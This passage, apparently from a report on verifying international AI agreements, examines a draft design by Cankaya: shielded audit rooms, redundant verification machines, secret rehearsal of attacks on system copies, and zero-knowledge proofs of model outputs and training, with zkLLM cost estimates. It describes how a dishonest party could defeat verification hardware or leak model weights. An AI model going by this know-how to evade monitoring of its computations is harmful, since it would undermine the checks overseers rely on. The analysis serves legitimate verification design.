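Deterrence does much less to protect the prover's secrets, because a leak is permanent. Even if the prover has a 90 percent chance of detecting an attempt to steal a training method, the verifier may risk getting caught, especially if it already plans to leave the agreement.

Cankaya's design partly accounts for this. The prover compares everything the verifier's devices send, not just a sample. The draft also requires stricter shielding for the audit room than for the rest of the data center, because the verifier controls programmable machines there that process weights and user data, and a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter. The prover's protection therefore depends on preventing leaks, with deterrence only as a supplement.

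An audit room in every data center lets the prover's data stay where it is, but each extra room gives the verifier another place to try to steal it. A single shared room is easier to guard, but the prover has to move its secrets there.

#### Shared flaws

With two machines, a dishonest prover needs to defeat only the verifier's to get a false pass, because it will make its own machine give the same result. Cankaya therefore recommends at least three machines, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, all with different hardware, software and suppliers.

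The benefit depends on how different the machines are. Suppose the prover has a 1 percent chance of defeating the verifier's machine and the same chance of defeating the third party's. If these chances are independent, the prover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating both. But if there is a 0.5 percent chance that the machines share a flaw the prover can exploit, the risk is at least 50 times as high.

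Sharing software is hard to avoid because the machines must produce identical answers, which is easiest when they run the same code. Each state could also search its complete copy of the shared software for flaws. Writing three separate versions would take more work and cause more mismatches without any tampering, but it is probably worthwhile for the controllers, which have little code.

#### Rehearsal on copies

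A state can also build a copy of the whole system and practice attacking it in secret. It would then use only the attacks that worked reliably on the copy, so a detection rate measured in open tests may be much too optimistic. Cankaya acknowledges this problem but argues that a real attack must still get past every layer at the same time. The parties could make practice less useful by randomly changing details of the real system, such as which spare devices are in use.

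Rechecking old records with newer tests also helps the verifier, because the prover can't practice evading tests that don't exist yet. The prover can search its copies of the verifier's old signals for hidden messages, but finding one won't undo the leak.

### Proofs that leave the secrets with the prover

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the audit room. The prover would run the check on its own machines and send the verifier a mathematical proof that the result is correct. The verifier's programmable machines would never handle the weights, so they could not leak them. Cankaya treats this as a tentative plan B that depends on the technology becoming good enough.

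The prover shows that it knows some secret values w for which

C(x, w) = y

C is a calculation that both sides know, x is its public input and y is its public output. For the contract request, C would include running the model and hashing the data. The public values would be the hashes of the request, the weights and the answer, and the private input w would contain the originals. A valid proof convinces the verifier that running the model with the committed weights on the committed request produces the committed answer.

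A simpler test shows how someone can check a calculation without repeating it. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, D. The verifier picks a random column of numbers r and checks whether

A(Br) = Dr

For tables with n rows and columns, this check takes on the order of n² steps, while ordinary multiplication takes n³. A wrong D almost always fails, because the prover couldn't know r when it produced D. Modern proof systems use related random checks for the whole calculation and add cryptography that hides the tables. The verifier's part is quick, but the prover has to do far more work than the original calculation.

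#### What the verifier can still see

The standard systems hide the weights but not the model's architecture, such as its number of layers and attention heads, because the architecture determines the form of the equations. That information could fit in a few thousand bits, and a rival might value it as much as some training methods. Cankaya cites newer work by Guo and colleagues that hides everything except the model's approximate size. However, it applies to convolutional networks, an older type used mainly for images, and not to language models.

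Proofs also use whole numbers, while AI chips normally calculate with rounded fractions. Converting a 13-billion-weight model to whole numbers barely affects how well it predicts text, but some of its answers may differ from those the tap recorded. An exact match would require the proof to reproduce the chip's rounding, which Cankaya describes as an open problem. The parties could accept a statistical match instead, but that would again leave room for hidden data.

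A proof covers one calculation and doesn't cover what else the chips were doing, so the prover's data centers would still need taps, shielding and compute accounting. Checking whether an answer breaks a rule requires another proof, covering the program that evaluates the answer. If that program is a model of the same size, the computation needed for proofs roughly doubles.

#### The cost for answers to users

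Cankaya bases the cost estimate on zkLLM, a 2024 system for proving the work of language models. The system took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens, so one chip can produce about 108 such proofs a day.

Suppose the prover has 200,000 AI chips that answer 1.7 × 10^10 requests a day. Each chip handles about one request a second, so a proof takes roughly 800 times as long as the answer. If the prover sets aside 100 chips, or 0.05 percent of the fleet, they can prove about 10,800 requests a day. By the rule of 3/n, a day without failures shows with 95 percent confidence that less than

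3 / 10,800 ≈ 0.028 percent

of the requests broke the rules. The proofs cover only one request in 1.6 million.

This makes proofs look much more practical than the 800-fold overhead suggests. But 0.028 percent of the requests is still about 4.8 million a day. That may be acceptable if the parties only want to limit how much computing goes into hidden work. If they want to ban help with biological weapons, a few requests could matter, and neither proofs nor re-running a random sample would reliably find them.

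The estimate also depends on the size of the model. Cankaya extends it to a model 100 times larger by assuming that the computation needed for a proof grows with the square root of the model's size, as it did in zkLLM's tests. That trend may not continue, because a larger model requires proportionally more arithmetic and the proof has to cover all of it. The table shows how many chips the same 0.028 percent limit would require.

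| Model | Assumed growth in cost | Time per proof on one chip | Chips needed | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights | Measured | 803 seconds | 100 | 0.05% |
| 1.3 trillion weights | Square root of size | 2.2 hours | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1.3 trillion weights | In proportion to size | 22 hours | 10,000 | 5% |

Requests have also grown longer. A coding agent may process 100,000 tokens, about 49 times as many as in the zkLLM test, and the computation needed for a proof would grow at least roughly in proportion. The figure in the bottom row could then exceed the capacity of the whole fleet unless the parties accepted a much weaker limit.

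Better hardware and methods should make proofs faster. Cankaya cites a survey of 25 open-source proof systems that found faster hardware to be the most promising improvement, with gains of 10 to 100 times. Part of that gain comes from moving the work to AI chips, which zkLLM already uses. An earlier system, ZKML, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with only 81 million weights. Cankaya's 2026 draft still relies on the zkLLM measurement, so the current proving time for the largest models is still extrapolated.

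#### Whether training can be proved

Nobody has shown that zero-knowledge proofs are practical for training a leading model. In the zkLLM result, processing 2,048 tokens with 13 billion weights takes about 5.3 × 10^13 operations, so the system proved about 6.6 × 10^10 operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need about 480 years to prove one of the shorter training segments from the earlier example, which has 10^21 operations.

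Proving 300 such segments would take about 143,000 chip-years, more than three times the chip time of the original run. If the chip time needed to prove each operation fell for larger models in line with Cankaya's square-root assumption, the proofs would still take about 40 percent of the run's chip time. Repeating the same segments takes 0.06 percent.

Smaller samples could help. For a model with a trillion weights, calculating the training gradient for one piece of 2,048 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^16 operations. At zkLLM's speed, one chip could prove that calculation in about two days, and 100 chips could prove 300 pieces in a week. But the prover would also have to commit to a gradient of a trillion numbers for every piece, and prove that it had added the gradients and updated the weights correctly. The verifier would still need the tests for gluing and false training code, because a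 proof of correct arithmetic would not rule out a forged record.

For the near future, proofs are therefore a better fit for checking a model's answers than for checking its training. They can also strengthen the audit room before they are efficient enough to replace it. If the prover keeps its original records, the verifier can ask years later for proofs about workloads that already passed the audit. A prover that had corrupted the verifier's machine to get a false pass would then have to produce a valid proof of a computation it never ran.
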